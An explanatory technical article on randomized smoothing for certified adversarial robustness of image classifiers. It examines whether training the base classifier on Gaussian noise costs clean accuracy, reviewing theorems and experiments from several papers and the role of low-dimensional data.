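# The clean-accuracy cost of training on noise for randomized smoothing, and the role of low-dimensional data

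## How randomized smoothing works and why its base classifier is trained on noise

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a machine-learning classifier provably resistant to small, malicious changes in its input. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to a class, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern image classifiers do well on ordinary test images, but an attacker can usually flip the answer with an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to notice. Many defences are empirical, meaning that engineers train a network on attacked images and check that the attacks they know about stop working. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke most of these defences. Smoothing is instead a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated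 size can change the answer at a given input.

The proof holds for any classifier, but engineers nearly always train the underlying classifier on images with added random noise. Theorists disagree about whether this lowers or raises accuracy on unattacked inputs, and part of the disagreement depends on how little of the input space real data occupy.

### The vote and its certificate

Start with any classifier $f$, the *base classifier*. To classify an input $x$, make many copies of it, add fresh Gaussian noise to each (an independent normal random number on every coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\beta$), run $f$ on all the copies, and return the class that comes up most often. The result is a new classifier $g$, the *smoothed classifier*:

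$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\left[f(x+V)=c\right],\qquad V\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\beta^2 I).$$

The number $\beta$ is the *smoothing noise*.

Suppose there are two classes, and $f$ gives the winning class on a share $p>\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies of $x$. Then $g$ returns that same class at every point closer to $x$ than

$$r=\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where distance is ordinary Euclidean distance and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This $r$ is the *certified radius*. With $\beta=0.25$ and a vote of 90 to 10, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and the radius is 0.32. For pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker change a single value by about 82 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or a hundred values by about 8 steps each.

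Cohen and colleagues prove this by looking for the worst case. Fix a perturbation $\delta$. The only known fact about $f$ is that it gives class A on a share $p$ of the Gaussian cloud centred at $x$. Among all classifiers with that property, which one loses the most votes when the centre of the cloud moves by $\delta$? An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, shows that it is the one with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, at distance $\beta\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. For that classifier the share of votes for A after the move is

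$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\beta}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\beta\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other $f$ does at least as well. And since the flat-boundary classifier is itself a possible $f$, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone. (Two earlier groups had proved guarantees of the same kind with smaller radii.)

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to get a lower confidence bound on its share of the votes, which replaces $p$ in the formula. If the bound falls below one half, the procedure abstains. With more than two classes, they treat all the remaining votes as if they went to a single runner-up, so the two-class formula still applies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*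 (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the same simplification as standard.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on $p$ at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, and $\Phi^{-1}$ of that is 3.8. So no input can get a certified radius above roughly $3.8\beta$ at that sample size, however good $f$ is. Certifying a radius of 1 requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.26, and in practice a good deal more, because the votes are rarely unanimous.

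### A blur followed by a threshold

With classes 0 and 1, the base classifier's output is a number, and the share of votes for class 1 is an average of that number over the noise. Write $\varphi_\beta$ for the density of the noise. Then

$$s(x)=\int f(x+v)\,\varphi_\beta(v)\,dv=(f*\varphi_\beta)(x),\qquad g(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ s(x)\ge\tfrac12 .$$

The star denotes convolution, which here means replacing the value at each point with a weighted average of the values around it. A convolution strictly has $x-v$ in the integral, but the sign makes no difference because Gaussian noise is symmetric. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (Pal and Sulam, 2023) bases its whole analysis on this form.

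Randomized smoothing can be pictured as blurring an image in which the region where $f$ returns 1 is black and the rest is white. The blur is a Gaussian of width $\beta$, and the smoothed classifier returns 1 wherever the blurred image is at least half black. The blur uses the hard 0-or-1 output of $f$, so a point where the network gives class 1 a probability of 51% counts as much as a point where it gives 99%.

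Blurring does not move a flat boundary, because the blurred value at signed distance $t$ inside it is $\Phi(t/\beta)$, which equals one half exactly at the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier gives back the same classifier, and that the certified radius is then the true distance to the boundary. Boundaries generally do move when they are curved or when they enclose regions that are narrow compared with $\beta$. Any accuracy the vote itself gains or loses must therefore come from the shape of the regions.

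### The length of the noise, and the reason for training on it

The case for training on Gaussian noise starts with the fact that, in high dimension, the noise vector nearly always has about the same length. Let the input have $d$ coordinates, and let $\sigma$ be the noise level when training and voting use the same one. The squared length of the noise is a sum of $d$ squares, each averaging $\sigma^2$, so the length is close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. *Thin shell phenomenon* (2025), a set of worked exercises on Roman Vershynin's textbook of high-dimensional probability, quotes the theorem that, for vectors with independent, well-behaved coordinates of unit variance, the typical gap between the length and $\sqrt d$ stays below a constant that does not grow with $d$.

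A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the standard benchmark CIFAR-10, has $d=3072$ coordinates. At $\sigma=0.25$ the noise has length 13.9, give or take about 0.2, so practically every noisy copy lies in a thin shell at that distance from the original.

Along any single direction chosen in advance, though, the same noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25. If a flat decision boundary lies 0.5 from the image, about 2.3% of the noisy copies fall on its far side, regardless of the number of dimensions. The vote can work because, although each copy lands 13.9 from the image, nearly all of that distance is in directions unrelated to any given boundary. The distance still matters for training. Cohen and colleagues observe that once $\sigma$ is moderately high, clean images and noisy images are virtually disjoint sets. A network trained only on clean images has had no training on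 inputs like those used in the vote, so it need not classify them sensibly, and in experiments it does badly.

The remedy is *noise-augmented training*, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and keeps its label. The level of this noise is the *training noise*, $\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha=\beta$, following earlier practice, and most later work has done the same. In 2026, Lin and colleagues still listed the need for this kind of training as one of the two main practical limits of smoothing, along with the computation that sampling requires. They propose a method meant to work without such training.

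There is also a more formal justification for $\alpha=\beta$, in an appendix to the 2019 paper. Suppose the aim is to make $f$ classify noisy copies of each training image $x_i$ as its label $c_i$, and so to maximize

$$\sum_i \log \mathbb{P}\left[f(x_i+V)=c_i\right].$$

The probability is an average of a yes-or-no indicator of whether the class came out on top. Gradient methods cannot handle this indicator, so we can replace it with the network's softmax score, which is a smooth approximation. The log of the probability is then approximated by the log of the average softmax score. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least the average of the log scores, which is the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss on noisy images. Ordinary training on noisy copies therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation of the target.

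That is a reasonable argument for larger certified radii but a weaker one for accuracy. The smoothed classifier's answer at $x$ depends only on which class gets more than half the votes, so raising the correct class from 60% to 90% enlarges the radius without changing the answer. The sum also treats each training image separately, with no term for how the network should classify points where noisy copies of images from different classes overlap.

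### The quantity in dispute

Inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ come from a joint distribution. The clean error, or risk, of a classifier $f$ is $R(f)=\mathbb{P}[f(X)\neq Y]$, and its *clean accuracy* is $1-R(f)$. Pal and Sulam write "benign" for "clean". Let $h(x)=\mathbb{P}[Y=1\mid X=x]$ be the true probability of class 1 at $x$. The *Bayes classifier* returns 1 where $h(x)\ge\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere, and no classifier has a lower clean error.

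Now let $f_\alpha$ be the base classifier that comes out of training at noise level $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{Smooth}_\beta(f_\alpha)$ the result of putting it to the vote at level $\beta$. The *excess risk* is

$$\Delta(\alpha,\beta)=R\big(\mathrm{Smooth}_\beta(f_\alpha)\big)-R(f_0).$$

Pal and Sulam assume a perfect learner, one that always finds the best possible classifier for the distribution it trains on. Then $f_0$ is the Bayes classifier, so $\Delta$ can't be negative. With a real network, $f_0$ is only the best classifier that training without noise produced, so $\Delta$ could in principle be negative.

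The requirements of deployment determine $\beta$. A user who wants a radius of 0.5 at inputs where the vote runs 90 to 10 needs $\beta=0.5/1.28=0.39$, however the classifier was trained. The training noise $\alpha$ can be chosen freely, so the question is which $\alpha$ minimizes $\Delta(\alpha,\beta)$ for a given $\beta$, and in particular whether any $\alpha>0$ does better than $\alpha=0$. Clean accuracy matters even to someone who only cares about attacks, because an input that $g$ misclassifies without an attack cannot count as correct under attack either.

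### What a perfect learner makes of noisy data

To answer the question in theory one has to know what $f_\alpha$ is. Let $p_X$ be the density of the clean data. Training on noise means seeing $Z=X+V$, with $V$ drawn from $\varphi_\alpha$ independently of $X$ and $Y$, together with the label of $X$. A perfect learner therefore finds the probability of class 1 given $Z=z$. The noisy point $z$ could have come from any clean point $x$, and the chance of that is proportional to how common $x$ is times how likely the noise is to carry $x$ to $z$, that is, to $p_X(x)\,\varphi_\alpha(z-x)$. Averaging $h$ with those weights gives

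$$\mathbb{P}[Y=1\mid Z=z]=\frac{\int h(x)\,p_X(x)\,\varphi_\alpha(z-x)\,dx}{\int p_X(x)\,\varphi_\alpha(z-x)\,dx}=\frac{\big((h\,p_X)*\varphi_\alpha\big)(z)}{\big(p_X*\varphi_\alpha\big)(z)}.$$

The base classifier $f_\alpha$ returns 1 where this is at least one half.

Pal and Sulam derive a simpler formula, $h*\varphi_\alpha$, which doesn't include the data density. Their derivation averages over the noise $v$ with weights $\varphi_\alpha(v)$, on the grounds that the noise is independent of the data. The noise is independent of $X$ but not of $X+V$, which is the learner's input. For example, if a noisy point lies just outside a dense cluster, the noise probably pointed away from the cluster. Weighting by the distribution of $V$ given $X+V$ restores the ratio.

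How far apart are the two formulas? Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{(h\,p_X)*\varphi_\alpha}{p_X*\varphi_\alpha}-h*\varphi_\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,\,p_X)}{p_X*\varphi_\alpha},$$

with the covariance taken over a Gaussian cloud of width $\alpha$ around $z$. It vanishes if the data are evenly spread over the reach of the noise. It also vanishes if $h$ is constant there, but then there is no boundary nearby to argue about. Outside those cases the formulas agree only by coincidence. They differ in another way too: the plain convolution needs a value of $h$ even at places where no data ever fall, while in the ratio $p_X$ multiplies those places by zero.

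Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, reach the same ratio by a different argument. Their defender receives an input that an attacker may have corrupted and averages the prediction over the clean inputs that could have produced it, weighting each by its density and by the probability of the corruption. They prove that this reduces to plain Gaussian averaging when the corruption is Gaussian, the model's parameters are fixed at a single estimate, and the prior over clean inputs is uniform (the even-spread condition again).

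A one-dimensional example shows that the difference matters. Suppose every point left of 0 belongs to class 1 and every point right of 0 to class 0, and the data is nine times as dense on the left, with the density on each side constant over several multiples of $\alpha$. The plain convolution equals one half at 0, so by that formula training on noise leaves the boundary at 0. But the ratio is 0.9 at 0 and falls to one half only at $z=1.28\alpha$, which is 0.32 for $\alpha=0.25$. Clean points of class 0 between 0 and 0.32 are therefore misclassified, and the vote doesn't correct these errors because there is only a single flat boundary. Most of the noisy points in that strip come from class 1, so class 1 is still the correct prediction there for noisy data.

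With a finite training set the clean density becomes a collection of $n$ points, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i\,\varphi_\alpha(z-x_i)}{\sum_i \varphi_\alpha(z-x_i)},$$

a weighted vote of the training labels in which nearer points count for more. Statisticians know this as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and *A Joint introduction to Gaussian Processes and Relevance Vector Machines* (2020) derives it in just this way, by putting a small bump of density on each data point and taking the conditional mean. *Exploring Adversarial Examples for Efficient Active Learning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021) cuts it off at one half to get a classifier. The link with noisy training is older than smoothing: *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) already treats Gaussian input noise as learning from a data density blurred by such bumps.

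At $\alpha=0.25$, increasing a training image's squared distance from $z$ by 1 reduces its weight by a factor of about 3,000, so a learner that fitted its noisy training set perfectly would behave much like a nearest-neighbour rule. Real networks don't fit that closely and presumably generalize better as a result, so the population formula with $p_X$ is the more useful idealization.

### Data that fill only part of the space

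For images, it is a strong assumption that the data are spread evenly over the distance the noise reaches. A common hypothesis is that images lie near a *data manifold*, a curved surface of few dimensions inside the space of all possible inputs. The number of input coordinates $d$ is called the *ambient dimension*, and the number $k$ of directions in which the data vary locally is the *intrinsic dimension*. At a point on the surface, Gaussian noise splits into *tangent noise*, which points along the surface and has length near $\sigma\sqrt k$, and *normal noise*, which points away from it and has length near $\sigma\sqrt{d-k}$. If $k$ were 30 in the CIFAR-10 example, the two lengths would be 1.4 and 13.8. The density of such data can be even in at most $k$ directions and drops sharply in the other $d-k$, so there is little reason to expect $h*\varphi_\alpha$ to describe what training on noise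 produces.

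## The case that training on noise costs clean accuracy

Adding noise to a training image spreads its label over a cloud of points. Where clouds from different classes overlap, the classifier can give only one answer, which will be wrong for some of the images the clouds came from. At prediction time, the smoothed classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, which averages over a second cloud. On the view that training on noise lowers clean accuracy, both steps shrink the region that a class occupies, and the vote does not undo the loss from training.

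### Labellings that noise training rules out

In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) study which assignments of labels to a training set a classifier can still reproduce after training on noise. They model the noise-trained classifier as a weighted vote of the training labels, much like the Nadaraya–Watson rule in the previous section. They assume at least three distinct training points and a network flexible enough to fit any labelling of them (one that *shatters* the training set). They then prove that there is a noise threshold below which the classifier can reproduce every labelling and above which at least one becomes impossible to reproduce.

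The proof gives one training point, $x_i$, the label −1 and all the others the label +1. At $x_i$ the point's own weight is $\varphi_\alpha(0)$. If the weights of the other points add up to more than that, the classifier returns +1 at $x_i$, and this labelling is out of reach. If every training point outweighs all the others combined at its own location, no labelling can fail. For Gaussian noise, the threshold is therefore the smallest $\alpha$ at which some training point satisfies

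$$\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\alpha^2}\right)=1 .$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the left side rises from 0 towards $N-1$, where $N$ is the number of training points. It therefore passes 1 at some $\alpha$ if and only if $N \geq 3$.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with nine points in the plane, one of them labelled −1, and noise spread evenly over a disc. When the disc has radius 1/8, no point influences any other and all nine keep their labels. When it has radius 2, three points of the other class influence the point labelled −1, and its label flips.

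Losing some labellings hurts only if the true one is among them. Gao and colleagues note that if the true labelling remains, the learner has fewer candidates to choose between and may need fewer examples. The first labellings to be lost are those in which a single point has a different label from everything around it, and in real data a label like that may well be a mistake.

The threshold also looks high for images. Suppose $\alpha=0.25$ and the other 49,999 CIFAR-10 training images all lie at the same distance from a given one. They would outweigh it only if that distance were less than 1.16. Changing every pixel value by 6 of the 255 brightness steps moves an image farther than that, so at this noise level only clusters of near-duplicates could cross the threshold. The theorem, taken literally, therefore leaves nearly every labelling of ordinary photographs intact. But real networks fit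 noisy data less closely than this weighted vote does, so they may lose labellings at lower noise levels than the theorem implies.

Gao and colleagues gave every training and test image in MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, a random label from 0 to 9. They trained a small convolutional network on this data for 200 epochs at various noise levels, and repeated the experiment 30 times with new random labels. Without noise, the network reproduced all of its training labels in every run. Its training accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, and taking the vote lowered it further. Test accuracy stayed near 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

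Training on noise makes arbitrary labels harder to memorize. It didn't lower test accuracy in this experiment, because nothing learned from random labels helps on test data. With the true labels of four image datasets, the group found that clean test accuracy fell as noise increased, but they raised the training noise and the smoothing noise together, so the curves don't show how much of the drop came from each. When they kept the smoothing vote but trained without noise, accuracy collapsed at lower noise levels than it had with noise training. That result counts against the view in this section, at least for networks as people train them in practice.

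### Regions that shrink under the vote

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) study the shape of the region that a classifier assigns to one class. They call the region *bounded* if it fits inside some ball, and measure its size by the radius $R$ of the smallest such ball. A bounded region has shrunk if its smoothed version fits inside a ball of radius less than $R$. A *semi-bounded* region extends to infinity but stays on one side of some flat boundary, as a cone does. It has shrunk if it reaches less far in a direction in which it was limited.

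The reason for the shrinkage is easiest to see at a point on the surface of a ball. The plane that touches the ball there cuts the noise cloud in half, and the ball fills only part of the inner half. Fewer than half of the noisy copies land inside, so with two classes the point drops out of the region. The effect grows with dimension. For a ball of radius 1 and two classes, Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that the region vanishes at $\sigma=0.651$ in 3 dimensions and at $\sigma=0.141$ in 50. They also prove that with $c$ classes, even if a class needs only a share $1/c$ of the votes to keep a point, its region has vanished by $\sigma=R\sqrt{c/d}$.

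Smoothing never makes a cone-shaped region vanish, but it moves the tip inward by a distance proportional to $\sigma$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the cone's axis and its side. At depth $t$ below the tip, the cone has radius $t\tan\theta$. The noise perpendicular to the axis has length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d-1}$, so the smoothed region's tip lies at a depth of about $\sigma\sqrt{d-1}/\tan\theta$. For $d=3072$ and $\sigma=0.25$, this depth is 13.9 when $\theta$ is 45 degrees, and still 0.24 when $\theta$ is 89 degrees and the cone is nearly flat.

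Neighbouring classes gain whatever one class loses, so the effect on accuracy differs between classes. Compact classes lose accuracy, while spread-out classes can improve. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the lowest and highest accuracy among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, both for classifiers trained on clean images and for classifiers trained at the same noise level as the vote. The figures for the noise-trained classifiers are averages over several runs.

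| Noise level σ | No noise in training: worst class | No noise in training: best class | Noise in training: worst class | Noise in training: best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 96% | – | – |
| 0.12 | 0% | 100% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 72% | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 98% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | – | – | 20.8% | 72.8% |

When the networks were trained without noise, at least eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy at $\sigma=0.25$. This is hard to attribute to geometry alone, because these networks had never trained on noisy images. The best class had 98% accuracy while eight had zero, which suggests that the networks assigned most noisy images to the same class.

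The figures for networks trained on noise are better evidence, because those networks have learned to handle noisy inputs. The accuracy gap between the best and worst classes still doubles, from 26 points at $\sigma=0.12$ to 52 at $\sigma=1.00$. In one comparison at $\sigma=1.00$, the classifier got 22% of cats and 68% of ships right.

The loss of accuracy eventually reduces robustness too. Among correctly classified images, the average certified radius rises from 0.34 at $\sigma=0.12$ to 1.80 at $\sigma=3.00$. If errors count as a radius of zero, the average over all test images peaks at 0.51 when $\sigma=0.50$ and falls to 0.32 by $\sigma=3.00$.

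### Why noise in training need not repair the loss

The table also shows a large benefit from noise training, which raises the worst class's accuracy from 0% to 55% at $\sigma=0.25$. Mohapatra and colleagues accept this. Their explanation is that a compact class has many of its points near its boundary, so training noise carries its label outwards and enlarges its region before the smoothing vote shrinks it. They object that the enlargement and the shrinkage need not be equal.

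They show this with data on a line. In a numerical case of their construction, half of all the data is at 0, in class 1. Another 44% is at −0.1 and the remaining 6% is at 0.9, both in class 2. Both noise levels are 0.25. The noise blurs together the points at 0 and −0.1, where class 1 outnumbers class 2 by 50 to 44, and the other 6% are too far away to affect this. A perfect learner trained on noisy data therefore assigns everything from about −0.13 to 0.57 to class 1, including the point at −0.1. The vote doesn't correct this, because about 54% of the noisy copies of −0.1 fall inside that interval. The smoothed classifier gets all of class 1 right but misclassifies 88% of class 2, for a clean error of 44%.

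A classifier trained without noise can have its boundaries anywhere between neighbouring data points. Here we choose the halfway points, −0.05 and 0.45. With the same vote, class 1 gets 41% of the copies of −0.1, 54% of the copies of 0 and 4% of the copies of 0.9. All three answers are correct, so the noise in training causes the entire error in this example. More generally, Mohapatra and colleagues prove that for suitable data of this kind, the region of class 1 grows in proportion to $\sigma^2$ and takes in most of class 2.

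Training usually draws one noisy copy of each image at a time, which gives only a rough estimate of the average over the noise. To test whether this explains the gap, Mohapatra and colleagues also trained with 10, 25 and 50 copies. At $\sigma=0.50$, the accuracy of the worst class was 46% with one copy, 51% with 10, 52% with 25 and 0% with 50. The modest gains at 10 and 25 suggest that rough estimation explains only a small part of the gap. The drop to 0% looks more like a training failure than a property of decision regions.

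### Two shrinkages and the error they add

Mohapatra and colleagues' geometric theorems compare a classifier with its own smoothed version and do not measure error. Their measure of shrinkage can also hide gains. Smoothing may fill in the hole of a hollow shell while reducing its outer radius, and the shell then counts as smaller even though it covers points it did not cover before. Gao and colleagues describe shrinkage in a set of possible labellings rather than in a region of space. Pal and Sulam construct a case in which the region shrinks in the ordinary sense, with the new region lying inside the old one. They follow this shrinkage through both the training and the vote, and calculate the resulting error.

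Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the positive regions are balls. Inside them the label is 1 with probability $0.5+\tau$, where $\tau>0$, and everywhere else it is always 0. Training noise and smoothing noise are uniform on balls of radius $\alpha$ and $\beta$ respectively, and both radii are smaller than the interference distance, which here is the smallest gap between any two positive regions. Under these assumptions, every $\alpha>0$ gives a higher clean error than $\alpha=0$.

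The proof starts with training. Noise added to a point $x$ inside one of the balls cannot reach any other positive region, so a perfect learner's score at $x$ is $0.5+\tau$ times the share of the noise that stays inside the ball. (This relies on the formula $h*\varphi_\alpha$, which assumes evenly spread data.) The share falls as $x$ moves away from the centre, and the learner returns 1 only where the share is at least $0.5/(0.5+\tau)$, which is a smaller ball with the same centre.

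The vote then shrinks the second, smaller ball in the same way, leaving a third. The base classifier now outputs exactly 1 inside the second ball and 0 outside, so a point keeps the answer 1 if at least half of its noisy copies land inside.

Let $\mathcal I$ be the union of the original balls and $\mathcal I_{\alpha,\beta}$ the union of the final ones, and let $p$ stand for the share of the data in a region. On $\mathcal I_{\alpha,\beta}$ the smoothed classifier returns 1 and is wrong with probability $0.5-\tau$. In the shells that the balls have lost it returns 0 and is wrong with probability $0.5+\tau$. Outside the original balls it is always right. Adding these up gives

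$$R=(0.5+\tau)\,p(\mathcal I)-2\tau\,p(\mathcal I_{\alpha,\beta}).$$

The Bayes classifier has error $(0.5-\tau)\,p(\mathcal I)$, so the excess risk is

$$\Delta(\alpha,\beta)=2\tau\,\big[p(\mathcal I)-p(\mathcal I_{\alpha,\beta})\big].$$

Training noise affects the error only through the region $\mathcal I_{\alpha,\beta}$, and it can only shrink that region. Suppose half of the data lie in the balls and $\tau=0.4$, so the Bayes error is 5%. If the vote alone removes shells containing a tenth of all the data from the region, the error rises to 13%. If training noise removes another tenth, the error rises to 21%.

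Curvature is only one of the causes. The labels in this construction are uncertain inside the balls and certain outside, which moves even a flat boundary. With $\tau=0.25$, two thirds of the noise around a point must fall on the positive side for its score to reach one half, so Gaussian training noise moves a flat boundary $0.43\alpha$ into the positive side. A flat boundary does not move if the labels are certain on both sides.

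Pal and Sulam also extend the theorem to learners that make mistakes. Their Theorem G.1 allows the learned score to differ from the ideal one by up to $\eta<0.5$ at any point, but requires the gaps between the balls to exceed twice the larger noise radius. They claim that training noise then raises both the highest and the lowest possible excess risk. The argument for the highest works when $\eta$ is below $\tau$.

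The claim fails for the lowest excess risk when $\eta$ is large. Without training noise, the ideal score outside the balls is 0, and an error smaller than 0.5 can't raise it to 0.5, so the learned regions never extend past the balls. With training noise, the ideal score just outside a ball is above 0, so a permitted error can push the boundary outwards and offset the shrinkage caused by the vote. In that case the proof gives a lowest excess risk of zero, which is lower than any learner could reach without training noise. An imperfect learner can therefore benefit from training noise even on data constructed to show its harm.

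### The same argument in 3072 dimensions

Gaussian noise in high dimension makes the shrinkage easy to calculate. Take a ball of radius $R$ in class 1, with evenly spread data of class 0 all around it and no uncertainty in the labels. A noisy copy of a point at distance $\rho$ from the centre lies at a distance close to $\sqrt{\rho^2+\beta^2d}$ from it, because the noise is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. Half of the copies stay inside when that distance equals $R$. The vote therefore shrinks the ball to a radius of about

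$$\sqrt{R^2-\beta^2d}.$$

Training noise takes off $\alpha^2d$ in the same way beforehand, which leaves

$$\sqrt{R^2-(\alpha^2+\beta^2)\,d}.$$

With the 3072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 and noise levels of 0.25, the radii come out as follows.

| Original radius | After the vote alone | After noise training and the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | vanishes | vanishes |
| 16 | 8.0 | vanishes |
| 20 | 14.4 | 4.0 |
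| 30 | 26.6 | 22.7 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

The vote removes every ball with a radius below 13.9, however the model was trained, so training on noise does no further damage to balls that small. It does the most visible damage at radii between 13.9 and 19.6, where balls would survive the vote alone but do not survive training on noise and the vote together.

Nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface, so even the small shrinkage in the last row removes almost all of it. When the radius falls from 100 to 99.0, the ball keeps only about one part in $10^{13}$ of its volume, and so of any data spread evenly through it. To keep half of its volume, a ball needs a radius of about 650 after the vote alone, and about 920 with noise training. Both radii are far larger than the cube of all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, which measures only 55.4 between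 opposite corners.

A half-space is the opposite extreme. The vote doesn't move its flat boundary, as the previous section showed, and under the same conditions neither does training noise. Regions that are round in $m$ directions and unbounded in the others fall between these extremes, and the formulas apply to them with $m$ in place of $d$. With $m=30$, the radius below which the vote destroys a region drops from 13.9 to 1.4. The size of the loss therefore depends on how many directions a region curves in, which is at most the number of pixels.

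In Theorem 4.1, Pal and Sulam prove that there are distributions on which training noise can only do harm, but they do not claim that images are among them. Their proof requires data with positive density everywhere. Without class 0 data around a ball, nothing pushes a noise-trained classifier's boundary inwards, and misclassifying a shell that contains no data does not lower clean accuracy.

The accuracies that Mohapatra and colleagues measured also show that trained networks do not have small enclosed regions of this kind. At $\sigma=1.00$, a noisy copy lies at a distance of about 55 from its original, while the smallest ball containing the whole cube of possible images has a radius of 27.7. The best class still kept 73% of its images, which is possible only if its region extends far outside the cube.

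## A bound on the added error for any data distribution

Pal and Sulam's ball construction shows that for some distributions, training noise can only do harm. Their Theorem 4.2 gives an upper bound on the excess risk $\Delta(\alpha,\beta)$ for decision regions of any shape, on any bounded domain. The bound rises with the training noise, which Pal and Sulam read as a sign that noise training shouldn't be expected to help without stronger assumptions about the data. The bound can't support that reading, and for images it is 100%.

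### The statement

Cut the input space into regions, each connected and without holes, on which the Bayes classifier gives a single answer. Choose a *confidence margin* $\tau$ between 0 and 0.5, and in each region keep only the points where the true probability $h(x)$ is at least $\tau$ away from one half. The *inradius* $\omega_k$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside what remains of region $k$. Call the centre of that ball $\hat x_k$. Then

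$$\Delta(\alpha,\beta)\ \le\ 1-\sum_k p_X\Big(B\big(\hat x_k,\ (\omega_k-r_\alpha-r_\beta)_+\big)\Big),$$

where $B(c,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $c$, $p_X(B)$ is the share of the data inside it, and the plus sign turns a negative radius into zero. The smoothing radius $r_\beta$ is the median length of the smoothing noise. The training radius $r_\alpha$ is the length that the training noise stays below with probability $0.5/(0.5+\tau)$.

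A larger $\tau$ makes $r_\alpha$ smaller but reduces the part of each region that the bound can use. For Gaussian noise in two dimensions, $r_\alpha$ is $1.18\alpha$ if every label is certain ($\tau=0.5$) and $1.89\alpha$ if $\tau=0.1$. In 3072 dimensions, $\tau$ hardly affects $r_\alpha$ because the noise nearly always has about the same length. At $\alpha=0.25$, $r_\alpha$ is 13.9 for $\tau=0.5$ and 14.0 for $\tau=0.1$.

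### The proof

Take a point $x$ in a region of class 1, and suppose that everything within distance $r$ of it belongs to the confident part of the region. Pal and Sulam take the noise-trained score at $x$ to be the average of $h$ over the noise. The noise shorter than $r$ contributes at least $0.5+\tau$ to that average, and the rest contributes at least 0, so

$$(h*p_\alpha)(x)\ \ge\ (0.5+\tau)\,\mathbb{P}\big[\|V\|\le r\big].$$

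The right side reaches one half at $r=r_\alpha$, so the base classifier still returns 1 at every point at least $r_\alpha$ inside the edge of the confident part.

If a ball of radius $r_\beta$ around $x$ fits inside this smaller set, at least half of the noisy copies of $x$ land where the base classifier returns 1, so the smoothed classifier still returns 1 at $x$. The smoothed classifier therefore agrees with the Bayes classifier at points at least $r_\alpha+r_\beta$ inside the edge.

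Pal and Sulam assume the worst case, that the smoothed classifier errs on every point outside these contracted sets, so the excess risk is at most the share of the data outside them. Finally, they replace each contracted set with a ball, because the radius of a ball after contraction is easy to write down.

The appendix gives this argument only for regions of class 1. For regions of class 0, the theorem as printed uses the length that the noise stays below with probability $0.5/(0.5-\tau)$. That number is greater than 1 for every positive $\tau$, so no such length exists. Repeating the argument with the classes swapped gives the right value. In a confident region of class 0, $h$ is at most $0.5-\tau$ inside the ball and at most 1 outside it. If a share $q$ of the noise stays inside, the score is at most $(0.5-\tau)q+(1-q)$, which is below one half when $q>0.5/(0.5+\tau)$. Regions of both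 classes therefore lose the same radius.

In a second slip, the appendix says that the bound decreases as $\alpha$ increases. The inequality just before that remark shows that the bound increases, as the main text correctly states.

### Unevenly spread data

The first step of the proof uses $h*p_\alpha$, and so assumes evenly spread data. Without that condition the bound can fail.

Suppose the domain is the line from −1 to 1, with class 1 to the left of 0 and class 0 to the right. A tiny interval around −0.24 contains 90% of the data, and a tiny interval around 0.24 contains the other 10%. The training noise and smoothing noise are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.1. The two radii add up to 0.236, so both clusters lie inside the contracted intervals and the theorem gives an excess risk of zero. But a perfect learner trained on the noisy data sees nine times as many points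 from the left cluster, so it places its boundary at 0.286. About 68% of the copies of 0.24 made with smoothing noise fall to the left of that boundary, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies all of class 0 and the excess risk is 10%.

With $\alpha=0$ the problem disappears, because the base classifier is then the Bayes classifier and the proof needs no formula for the noisy score. The theorem really does hold for any data distribution in that case. For $\alpha>0$ it is a theorem about the classifier obtained by thresholding $h*p_\alpha$. (Twice the base classifier's error on noisy inputs is also an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's clean error, and needs no even spread.)

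### A ceiling on error is a floor under accuracy

Even where the bound holds, it limits how bad things can get. Rearranged, it reads

$$\text{clean accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-R(f_0)-\text{bound}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ lowers the right side, so the guaranteed minimum accuracy falls. The actual accuracy may still rise or fall, provided it stays at or above that minimum. If the upper bound on excess risk rises from 20% to 40% as $\alpha$ increases, the true excess risk could fall from 15% to 5%.

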